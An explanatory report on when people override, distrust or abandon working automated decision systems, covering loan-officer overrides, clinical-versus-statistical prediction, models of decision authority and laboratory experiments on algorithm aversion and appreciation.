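# When Organisations Overrule or Abandon Working Automated Systems, and What This Does to Oversight

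## What counts as overruling or abandoning a working system

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use automated systems to recommend decisions and often keep a person in charge of the result. That person can accept the system's output, replace it or, with enough authority, stop using the system. Social scientists have compared human judgement with fixed rules since the 1920s, when people applied the rules by tallying points on paper.

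Take a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026). It lends to small businesses. Its model draws on about 20,000 variables and recommends approval or rejection, together with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then decides. Suppose the model rejects a shopkeeper whose debts have grown for two years. The officer finds out that the money went on rebuilding the family house and that the work is finished, and approves the loan. (One officer at the lender explained a borrower's rising debts in just this way.)

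The approval is an *override*, which is a human decision that replaces the system's output in a single case. The officer had *private information*, meaning relevant information available to the human but not to the system. An override can also change a loan's terms without reversing the decision to lend. On the loans they approved in 2024, officers at this lender charged 14.5% interest on average, where the model had recommended 18.2%.

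If the managers had ordered two points off the model's rate for every food business, that would be an *overlay*, a standing human adjustment to a model's outputs across many cases. *Withdrawal*, or abandonment, is an organisation's decision to stop using a system, temporarily or permanently. The lender has come close to withdrawal. Its officers made decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and the model made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the lender put officers back in charge and kept the model's output as advice. It wanted to reach customers about whom a model has less information, and the government had capped interest rates. Because the model stayed in use but no longer made the decisions, this was a change in *human oversight*, the arrangement by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it.

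### When a system works

A *working system* does better than the available alternative on a stated, measured outcome, even if it makes many mistakes. For the lender, the outcome is profit, and whether the model counts as working depends on the alternative. Chen and colleagues put the average profit per loan at 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions and 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the model. So the model alone did worse than officers who had its advice. These figures don't show whether it would beat officers with no model at all, as in 2016. The 12,109 yuan is also an estimate, because nobody could observe how the loans would have performed on the model's terms. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often, and that money withheld from rejected applicants would have earned the previous month's average rate.

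A system can pass this test and still deserve to be abandoned, for instance because it does harm that the measure leaves out. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, a study of one bank's loan records, found that strict use of the bank's own scoring model denied more low- and moderate-income applicants than a credit-bureau score or a simple judgemental system would have. A bank that tracked only its default rate would not see this difference. A system that works may also be illegal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to use an applicant's race or sex in a credit decision, even if either would predict default well.

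A working system can also stop working when conditions change. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a bank's controlled experiment in which it paid some loan officers by the volume they lent. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. The borrowers looked the same on paper as before, but defaults rose by 24%. The bank's default model, as the two economists reconstructed it, lost its predictive power, so its good record under the old pay scheme was no longer a reason to rely on it. They attribute this to officers under the new scheme overlooking bad signs that never reach an application form.

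### The four outcomes

For a single case, the system's output is correct or wrong, and the person accepts it or overrides it.

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Output correct | Correct decision | False override (algorithm aversion is one possible cause) |
| Output wrong | Missed error (automation bias is one possible cause) | Caught error |

*Algorithm aversion* means preferring human judgement to an algorithm even when the algorithm is known to do at least as well. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues popularised the term with experiments published in 2015. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that, after ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model". *Automation bias* means following a wrong machine output, or missing a problem the machine did not flag, because one relies on the machine instead of checking for oneself. *Algorithm appreciation*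 means giving more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. This can help or hurt, depending on whether the advice is good.

The biases are possible explanations for the outcomes recorded in the table. An officer who checks a file carefully and still misses the model's mistake has accepted a wrong output without automation bias. Likewise, an officer who overrides a correct output may have had a sensible reason that happened not to matter.

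Two rates summarise how well someone supervises a system. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the human overrides, and the *false-override rate* is the share of its correct outputs that the human overrides. The plain override rate counts both kinds of override together. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. One officer overrides exactly those 100. Another overrides 10 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the correct ones, which is about what picking files at random would achieve. Both have an override rate of 10%. Similarly, a rate near zero could come from a person who has stopped checking or from one who carefully checks a model that is nearly always right.

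In the Zhejiang loans, the officer's decision earned more relative to the model's, by 0.46% of the loan amount, when the officer's notes mentioned support from the borrower's family. It earned less, by about 1%, when the officer and borrower came from the same home town. These are correlations, but they are consistent with officers departing from the model sometimes because of what they know and sometimes out of favouritism, which a count of overrides doesn't distinguish.

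The table is hard to fill in, partly because some outcomes are never observed. The Zhejiang study covers only loans that officers approved. When an officer rejected an applicant whom the model would have accepted, there was no loan and so no repayment record. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where outcomes are seen only for some decisions. In the standard court example, nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Chance also makes individual outcomes weak evidence. A lender may be right to refuse everyone with a 30% risk of default, even though 70% of them would have repaid. One applicant who would have paid on time does not prove the refusal was a mistake, so judging a model or its supervisor takes many cases.

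### Clinical and statistical prediction

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl (1996) cite in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored the records of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois by tallying 21 factors that experts thought favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided.

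Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, posed this as a general question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" to mean combining the facts of a case in one's head, and "statistical prediction" to mean combining them with a fixed rule such as an equation or a table. Both methods can use the same kinds of facts. A psychiatrist's impression of a patient, for example, can go into an equation. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods. The rule matched or beat the clinician in all but one, and a later correction turned that exception into a draw.

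The same book contains the classic argument for overriding. In its example, an equation gives a 0.90 probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with 0.90, because the injury makes the trip very unlikely. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare. Discussions of overriding still use *broken leg* to mean a rare, nearly decisive fact that the model leaves out.

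People are too ready to see a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overruling the formula. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who took up Meehl's case in the 1970s, kept hearing objections that began "I knew someone once with" some unusual trait who had defied the formula. People remember such stories, but nobody keeps a list of the exceptions that turned out badly.

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), asked how good a formula has to be in order to beat an expert. A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. In a "proper" one, statistics chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes; in an "improper" one the weights come from somewhere cruder. His main example was graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, where the aim was to predict how faculty would later rate each student. The predictors were a standard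 test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings. A proper model managed 0.38. Putting the three predictors on a common scale and simply adding them, with equal weights, gave 0.48. (The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year.)

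Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely alter the ranking. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Equal weights also avoid the noise that fitted weights pick up from a small sample. The expert's contribution is to know which variables matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the individual features they had coded did.

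He also had evidence from banking. In 1976 Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better than that. But the officers saw only the ratios and could not telephone the firm or ask what the debt was for, so the study tests how well people combine figures and doesn't show whether private information would have helped.

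None of these formulas predicts well in absolute terms, and some people rejected them for that reason. One dean, told that a model's predictions correlated 0.4 with later success and the committee's 0.2, replied that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes also reports what may be the first withdrawal in this literature. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis that had outperformed every one of 29 trained clinicians in a published test. The hospital dropped the formula, saying it made "obvious errors". It surely did make some, but Dawes gives no count, so it is unclear whether it made more than the hospital's own staff.

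Grove and Meehl later gathered 136 studies that compared the two methods on health or human behaviour. They counted a study for one side when the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. The 8 had no field or type of expert in common. In most of the studies the clinicians had more data than the formula, including everything it used, so they should have won more often if broken legs were common and people were good at spotting them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

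This is strong evidence about how human forecasts compare with mechanical ones, but weaker evidence about supervisors, who see the system's output first and depart from it only sometimes. A person could forecast worse than the formula on average and still be right about the few cases worth changing. Grove and Meehl point out that practitioners cannot follow both forecasts when the two disagree, which answers the common objection that the controversy is needless because good practitioners "use both". If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the committee predicts that he will do badly, the school must still either admit him or turn him down, so somebody has to decide which forecast to follow.

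### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Engineers studied the problem in cockpits and control rooms, where people monitor automated systems. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defined four terms that the field still uses. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

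Misuse tends to produce missed errors, and disuse tends to produce false overrides. The engineers looked for causes in both the machine and the person, and they considered false alarms a common cause of disuse. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1% of normal checks. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Operators who learn to ignore that alarm are responding to their experience of it, and resetting the threshold would do more good than retraining them. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse (2002)* adds that people may misjudge how useful the automated and manual options are, or fail to notice that they have a choice.

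Abuse concerns the organisation's conduct rather than the operator's. A manager can appoint a reviewer but give her only ninety seconds per case, or no authority to change anything. Bank supervisors ask for *effective challenge*, which means critical review of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed.

Several kinds of evidence bear on why people accept, override or withdraw automated systems, and each has limits. Formal theory can show when an override should improve the outcome, but it relies on hard-to-check assumptions about what the person knows. Laboratory experiments control what each participant sees, but the participants seldom have a job or a customer to lose. Records of overrides in courts, shops and agencies cover real decisions but suffer from selective labels, because outcomes are seen only for the choices people made. Field experiments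 avoid much of that problem by randomising, but usually inside a single firm whose staff and customers may be unusual. Interviews and official inquiries record the reasons people chose to give, often after the event. Reports of withdrawn systems over-represent failures big enough to make the news.

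## Theory: when overruling or quitting a system makes sense

Simple arithmetic shows how good a supervisor has to be at picking out a model's mistakes before her overrides improve its results.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Take a yes/no decision, where overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a correct output spoils it. Suppose for now that every mistake costs the same. Let e be the system's error rate, h the supervisor's catch rate and f her false-override rate. She corrects a share h × e of all cases and spoils a share f × (1 − e), so accuracy with her in place is

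1 − e + h × e − f × (1 − e)

Her overrides help only if h × e is greater than f × (1 − e). Put another way, more than half of her overrides have to be right. For 1,000 cases the numbers come out like this:

| System's error rate | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | rises from 90% to 91.5% |
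| 10% | 30% | 10% | 30 of 100 | 90 of 900 | falls from 90% to 84% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 12 of 20 | 49 of 980 | falls from 98% to 94.3% |

The first and last rows describe the same supervisor working in the same way, but she became harmful because the system got better. Rearranged, the condition requires h/f to exceed (1 − e)/e, which is 9 when the system errs in 10% of cases and 49 when it errs in 2%. If she still caught 60% of the errors at the 2% error rate, she would have to keep her false-override rate below about 1.2% to be useful.

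A supervisor who does harm can also become helpful if the model's error rate rises. The weaker supervisor in the middle row has a ratio of 3, so she does harm at a 10% error rate but would help once it passed 25%, if her own two rates stayed the same. An organisation that judges its reviewers only in ordinary times may undervalue people who would be useful when the model breaks down.

Meehl's broken leg passes the test easily because people with freshly broken legs almost never go to the cinema, which makes f tiny. But if an officer feels a vague unease about 30% of the model's wrong outputs and 10% of its correct ones, she is in the same position as the supervisor in the middle row, and acting on the feeling makes the results worse.

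The formula holds h and f fixed when e changes, but they probably change with it. A better system may have eliminated the errors that people used to spot, which would lower h. Or the remaining errors may mostly require private information to spot, which could raise h. The formula also leaves out the supervisor's time.

Different mistakes also rarely cost the same. Suppose a good loan earns a bank $1,000 and a default loses it $5,000. Overrides then help if h × e × (saving from a right override) exceeds f × (1 − e) × (cost of a wrong one). At a 10% error rate, the supervisor's h/f ratio must exceed 45 to justify overriding rejections, but only 1.8 to justify overriding approvals.

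If the better supervisor reviews 1,000 rejected applicants, of whom 100 would have repaid, she approves 60 good loans worth $60,000 and 45 that default, costing the bank $225,000. If she instead reviews 1,000 approved applicants, of whom 100 will default, she saves the bank $300,000 and turns away $45,000 of good business. Even the weaker supervisor, who cut accuracy to 84%, would make the bank $60,000 by reviewing the approved applicants. A fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that overriding was a mistake.

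### Quitting as a learning problem

People decide whether to stop using a system based on how good they believe it is overall, which they have to infer from results in which luck plays a large part. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) models this decision for robo-advice, the automated management of a customer's investments.

In their model, the quality of the service is the average return it earns above what the client would have earned without it. She cannot observe this directly. She joins with an estimate m₀, sees a return y (also measured against what she would have earned alone), and revises her estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

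m₁ = m₀ + k × (y − m₀), where k = s / (t + s)

Here t is the precision of her initial belief and s is the precision of a single return as evidence. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a confident client has a large t and a noisy return has a small s. The weight k is therefore small for a confident client and large for an unsure one. In the simplest version of the model, she leaves if m₁ falls below her threshold, the minimum advantage she requires to keep using the service. Someone who dislikes leaving her savings to a machine has a high threshold. The economists also add a random term, so that clients with identical experiences don't all leave together.

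Two hypothetical clients both expect the service to beat their own investing by 4% a year, and both have a threshold of 1%. In the first year the service trails by 8%. One client's initial belief is only as precise as a single year's return, so k is 1/2, her estimate drops to 4 − 6 = −2%, and she quits. The other client's belief is nine times as precise, so k is 1/10, her estimate drops to 4 − 1.2 = 2.8%, and she stays. Neither reasoned badly, and their decisions differed only because their initial beliefs were not equally precise.

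Greig and colleagues count three things as algorithm aversion: a high threshold, a low initial estimate, and uncertainty about that estimate. This is broader than the usual definition, which doesn't cover a client who leaves because she doesn't know whether the service is any good. The high threshold comes closest to the usual definition, since a client with one would leave a service even if she knew it was slightly better than the alternative.

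The data came from Personal Advisor Services, run by the American asset manager Vanguard, and covered about 55,000 investors between January 2014 and March 2018. They were 64 years old on average and had about $758,000 each in the service. An algorithm chose their portfolios. A human adviser explained the plan and helped with matters such as tax and estate planning, but had almost no influence on the investments. The clients earned more on average than Vanguard customers who had considered the service and were managing their own money. By that measure the system worked, though customers were not randomly assigned to join or stay out.

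Vanguard assigned advisers to new clients almost at random, based on who was free for the first call and had room for more clients. The researchers rated each client's adviser by the share of that adviser's *other* clients who stayed, and split the advisers at the median. Clients of advisers above and below the median were similar when they joined, with small differences in age, sex and time as Vanguard customers.

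After three years, 90.6% of the clients with high-retention advisers were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of the rest. The gap in quitting rates was wider after the stock market fell. Among clients of low-retention advisers, 0.37% quit in a month that followed a rise in the market and 0.51% in a month that followed a fall. Among clients of high-retention advisers, the figures were 0.28% and 0.30%. In the model, high-retention advisers reduced the sensitivity of quitting to performance by about 90%.

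*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, supports the finding that advisers matter but complicates the learning explanation. Clients of high-retention advisers again barely reacted to their own losses in the previous month. But when their average return since joining was negative, their monthly quit rate rose by 30%, from 0.33% to 0.43%, compared with a 41% rise for other clients. This difference is much smaller than the first version suggested.

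The new version also re-estimates how confident clients were at the start. Clients with a high-retention adviser behaved as though they had already seen about 20 years of the service's returns, compared with about 12 years for clients with a low-retention adviser. This implies that the better advisers cut the variance of clients' initial beliefs by around 40%, down from the 90% estimated in the 2023 paper. In the new estimates, most of the benefit comes from clients finding the service more pleasant to use, or trusting it more, regardless of returns. The better adviser was worth as much to a client as a one-off payment of 9.6% of her wealth, and extra confidence alone accounted for only 0.4%.

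The learning model predicts that clients who have watched the service for longer will react less to a single bad month, but this has not held up well. The 2023 paper found no detectable reaction among experienced clients, but the 2025 estimates show almost no difference between long-standing and newer clients of low-retention advisers. A loss raised their monthly quit rates by 0.14 and 0.16 percentage points, respectively.

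Meeting records show that high-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, against 115 for the others, and that the extra time came from meetings they arranged themselves. The low-retention advisers spent more time with clients when markets fell, apparently too late. In exit interviews, their clients were more likely to say that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach. But every client in the study had access to a human, so the results cannot show how many would have left a fully automated service.

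Short-run results are poor evidence here. In the 2025 version, the service's advantage averaged 0.21% a month, while monthly returns had a standard deviation of about 1.35%. If returns are normally distributed, as the model assumes, a service with this advantage would still fall behind in about 44% of months and 30% of years.

Uncertainty also gives clients a reason to stay, which the two-client example leaves out. In the 2025 model, clients decide every month whether to stay and cannot come back after leaving. Staying therefore has an *option value*, the chance to discover that the service is good. An unsure client has more to discover, so she should tolerate a lower expected payoff before she quits, even though each bad return lowers her estimate more than a confident client's.

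In the model, a client who leaves after a run of bad luck no longer sees the service's returns, so she never learns that she was wrong to leave. An organisation considering withdrawal faces much the same problem, but it can sometimes avoid it by leaving the system running in the background and comparing its outputs with what happens. That works for sales forecasts, but less well for loans or bail, where outcomes are seen only for people who were given the loan or released (the "selective labels" problem).

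### Formal and real authority

The arithmetic of overriding used a fixed catch rate for the supervisor. In practice, her catch rate depends on how carefully she checks, which may depend on who has the final say.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A manager with the right to decide but no time to study the options will usually approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has the real authority. A risk model can gain real authority in the same way when the official who must approve its outputs knows only the score. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, used the phrase "real machine authority" for a related worry, that human judgement may get worse as one person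 has to monitor more kinds of situation.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the 1997 model to an organisation that can give the decision to an employee or to an AI. There are several possible projects, and some are disastrous, so nobody will choose blind. If neither the employee nor the AI finds out what the projects are worth, the organisation does nothing and gets 0. Its best project is worth 1. The employee's favourite is worth a little less to the organisation, α. The AI finds out with probability r and then picks the organisation's best project. The employee finds out with probability q, which rises with her effort, and effort is unpleasant. Whoever lacks the final say can still pass on what they know. The organisation's expected payoff is then

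- q × α + (1 − q) × r if the employee decides
- r + (1 − r) × q × α if the AI decides

For any fixed q the AI should decide, because who decides matters only when the AI and the employee both know the payoffs and prefer different projects. The case for leaving the decision with the employee is that she works harder when her effort gets her the project she wants. If the AI has the final say, her effort matters only when the AI has failed to find an answer.

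Suppose r is 0.6, α is 0.9, and the organisation's best project gives the employee half the benefit she would get from her own favourite. The economists' formulas, with the simplest effort costs they use, give the middle two columns below. The last column shows what would happen if the employee's effort never changed.

| Arrangement | Employee's chance of finding out | Organisation's payoff | Payoff if that chance stayed at 0.7 |
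|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Employee decides, AI advises | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AI decides, employee fills the gaps | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The organisation does best by letting the AI decide if employees' effort is fixed, but does best with no AI if their effort responds to it. The best choice therefore depends on how much people slacken, or "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it. They conclude that an organisation may sensibly use a less reliable AI than it could build, and might even prefer a biased one whose choices the employee dislikes so much that she does the work herself. In the example, an AI with the final say would have to find the answer about 89% of the time before the organisation gained from having it.

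That result deserves some suspicion. This version of the model assumes that an employee without an AI works hard enough to find out every time, which is generous about human effort and makes any AI look like a distraction. The model also leaves out bonuses, spot checks and professional pride, which might keep people attentive without making the AI worse. Athey said in an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs. In the model, if the AI is good enough that r is at least as large as α, it should decide however hard the employee would have worked.

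### Blame and the safe personal choice

A supervisor can also check a case thoroughly, see that the system is probably wrong, and follow it anyway. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who has useful private information but is reluctant to go against a recommendation.

They start from the rule that a person should follow when nothing distorts her choice. Take the risky action only if the probability of a bad outcome is at most

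(cost of wrongly playing safe) / (cost of wrongly playing safe + cost of wrongly taking the risk)

With the loan figures above, the threshold is 1,000 / (1,000 + 5,000), so an officer should approve anyone whose default risk she estimates at 16.7% or less. Her estimate should already account for the model's recommendation.

Now suppose that if the officer approves someone the model would reject and the borrower defaults, she faces an audit that is as bad for her as a further $4,000 loss. This personal penalty lowers her threshold for those applicants to 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. She estimates a 14% risk of default for one such applicant, whose debts she knows paid for a house that is now finished. The bank would want her to approve the loan, but she rejects it, and her private information goes unused.

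McLaughlin and Spiess show that people would behave the same way without a penalty from an employer if they treated the recommendation as a reference point and felt losses relative to it more keenly than gains. They cite Alex Albright's study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

Their simplest example illustrates the damage. A person and a machine each get one of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the numbers add up to 1 or more. With equal error costs, the person alone gets 25% of cases wrong. If the machine recommends caution whenever its number is above one half, and she uses that advice sensibly, her error rate falls to 12.5%. If she is so afraid of ignoring a warning that she always obeys it, her error rate is 18.75%, and she loses half the benefit of the advice. In other cases, when the penalties are heavy and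 the machine has much less information than she does, she can do better with no recommendation.

The system could issue the intimidating recommendation less often, or give no recommendation when it is unsure, leaving the person to use her own judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the person faces no penalty for deciding without a recommendation, some policy of this second kind does at least as well as the person or the machine alone. That condition may be hard to meet in practice, since an official who releases someone after the system returned "don't know" could still have to explain why.

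Decision-makers also get more blame for taking a risk that turns out badly than for being too cautious, so when the system recommends caution, deferring to it is the safe choice for them personally. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she jails one who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a test that the system advised may face a malpractice suit. A manager who turns down a good applicant never has to explain that person's performance.

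When the system recommends taking a risk, overriding it can be the safer choice for the person deciding. The basic model excludes this case because it assumes that the person and the organisation agree about all costs except the penalty for deviating, so the only distortion is too much deference. Suppose instead that the bank blames its officer whenever a loan she approved defaults, whatever the system recommended, and that each default is as bad for her as a $9,000 loss. Her threshold is again 10%, but it now applies to every applicant. If the system recommends approving an applicant with a 14% risk of default, she overrides it even though she knows nothing that contradicts the recommendation.

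So the same fear can make an official seem submissive in some cases and stubborn in others. A judge who jails defendants whenever the system advises it, and often when it doesn't, may have no general attitude to algorithms. An override rate that pools both kinds of recommendation would hide this pattern from anyone using the rate to monitor reviewers. The pattern could also reverse where the cautious mistake is the visible one, for example when rejected customers can appeal but defaults take years to appear.

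McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the person interprets the recommendation correctly and knows how reliable it is. They do not estimate how large the personal penalties are in any real court or hospital. Pressure to follow the system is also not always harmful. If a judge is too ready to jail people, a penalty for departing from a recommendation to release could improve her decisions, even though it would also discourage her from acting on information only she has.

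## Laboratory experiments on rejecting algorithmic advice

An investor who quits a good service after one bad year may be reasoning well, because she cannot tell whether the service is poor or was unlucky. Experimenters can remove much of that uncertainty. They build a model that performs better than their participants, show its record to some of them, and count how many still reject it.

### Seeing the model err

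Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report five experiments of this kind, with about 2,400 participants, in *Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err*. In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read the files of real former students, which included information such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. They then predicted each student's percentile rank on a measure of success that combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer, and later promotions and raises. A statistical model also predicted each student's rank from the same information.

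The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 predictions and also saw the right answers. A third made its own predictions and saw the model's alongside, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then moved on to ten new students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the right answer. Before starting, participants had to choose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten.

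The model was not very accurate, but its average error of 22 percentiles was smaller than the participants' 27. Yet people who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Seeing themselves make larger errors did not significantly discourage them from using their own judgement. The researchers found the same pattern when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions, and again when the task was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's.

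Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and for 610 of them the model had the smaller average error. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. (In the smaller airline experiment, with 410 participants, this difference could have been chance. In a repeat with 1,036 it was clear.)

Part of the participants' reaction to watching the model was a reasonable correction of their expectations, which a Bayesian would also have made. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but people managed about two. Those who had watched the model expected it to get about 15, which was still far too high.

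The choice that followed is harder to defend. People who had seen both sets of predictions still expected the model to get 16 states exactly right and themselves only nine. Among all participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. In every group, participants thought a perfect prediction was more likely to come from the model. These results count against an older explanation, that people hold out for a human because only a human might get everything right.

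In the admissions experiment, people who had watched the model perform were also less confident in it, averaging about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't. The two groups had similar confidence in their own predictions. Those who had watched the model were about as confident in it as in themselves, and most of them chose the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues made the target easier by paying for any prediction within 20 percentiles, participants grew more confident in themselves and chose the model less.

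Participants also thought people were better than the model at detecting exceptions among the business students, though not among the states. This belief in "broken legs" was misplaced here, because the participants had no information that the model lacked.

### Room to adjust

In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted how 20 real high-school students had scored on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. All were told that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they could earn up to $5 for keeping their own average error small.

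In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

In an online experiment with 816 people, 47% accepted a model whose forecasts they could not change. When people could adjust the forecasts, the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered: 71% accepted the model with a limit of ten or five percentiles, and 68% with a limit of two. People did not use all of the adjustment they were allowed. Those with the two-percentile limit moved the forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles.

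Participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustments often made the forecasts worse. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, people who adjusted the model by up to ten percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, which was not statistically different from the 18.2 of those who left it alone. People who adjusted without a limit missed by 20.3, and those who ignored the model missed by 24.5. These groups had chosen their own methods, so they may have differed in other ways. But in the first round, when methods were assigned at random, people who could adjust freely also did slightly worse than people held to the model.

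Having some control early on also made people more willing to give it up later. In the second round, 30% of those who had been free to adjust the model in the first round chose to leave it untouched, compared with 12% of those who had never been allowed to change it.

In a further experiment, the researchers offered some people the model's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant. Letting people adjust the forecasts by five percentiles raised acceptance of both, from 46% to 69% for the model's and from 21% to 41% for the human's.

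This remedy does little for oversight, because a reviewer who can move a forecast by only two percentiles cannot correct one that is wrong by 40. The organisation gains her acceptance but not much of a check on the model. That matters little if she has no information that the model lacks, but it would matter a good deal in a case like the Zhejiang shopkeeper's, where the officer needed to reverse a rejection. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly note that large adjustments may sometimes improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

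### Preferring the algorithm

Four years after the first aversion experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite effect in *Algorithm appreciation*. They gave everyone the same advice and varied only the label. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and the rest that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both labels were accurate, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

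The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and then says 153 scores 0.5. Participants averaged 0.45 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

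The gap was similar when people forecast where songs would land in the American charts (a weight of 0.37 for algorithmic advice against 0.21 for human advice). It also appeared when they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26), a task that seems suited to human intuition. The team asked 119 academic researchers, recruited mostly through a society for the study of decision making, to predict this last result. The researchers expected people to give the human advice more weight.

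People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that the algorithm averaged the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice was one guess picked at random from the same 314. The most accurate policy is to adopt the average, and to move one's own estimate about halfway towards a single stranger's guess. People moved about a third of the way towards the algorithm's advice and a quarter of the way towards the stranger's, so they gave the algorithm more weight but fell further short of the best policy for using it.

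Participants' preference for the model was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 experiments but did not show participants any results. When participants were asked whose forecast should decide their bonus, 88% chose the model's over another participant's, and 66% chose the model's over their own.

The preference for algorithmic advice also weakened among professionals. The team recruited 70 people who worked in American national security and 301 from an online panel. All of them estimated the weight in the photograph and the chances of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The online panel relied more on advice when it was labelled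 as coming from an algorithm. The professionals relied little on advice from any source, and when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online panel's.

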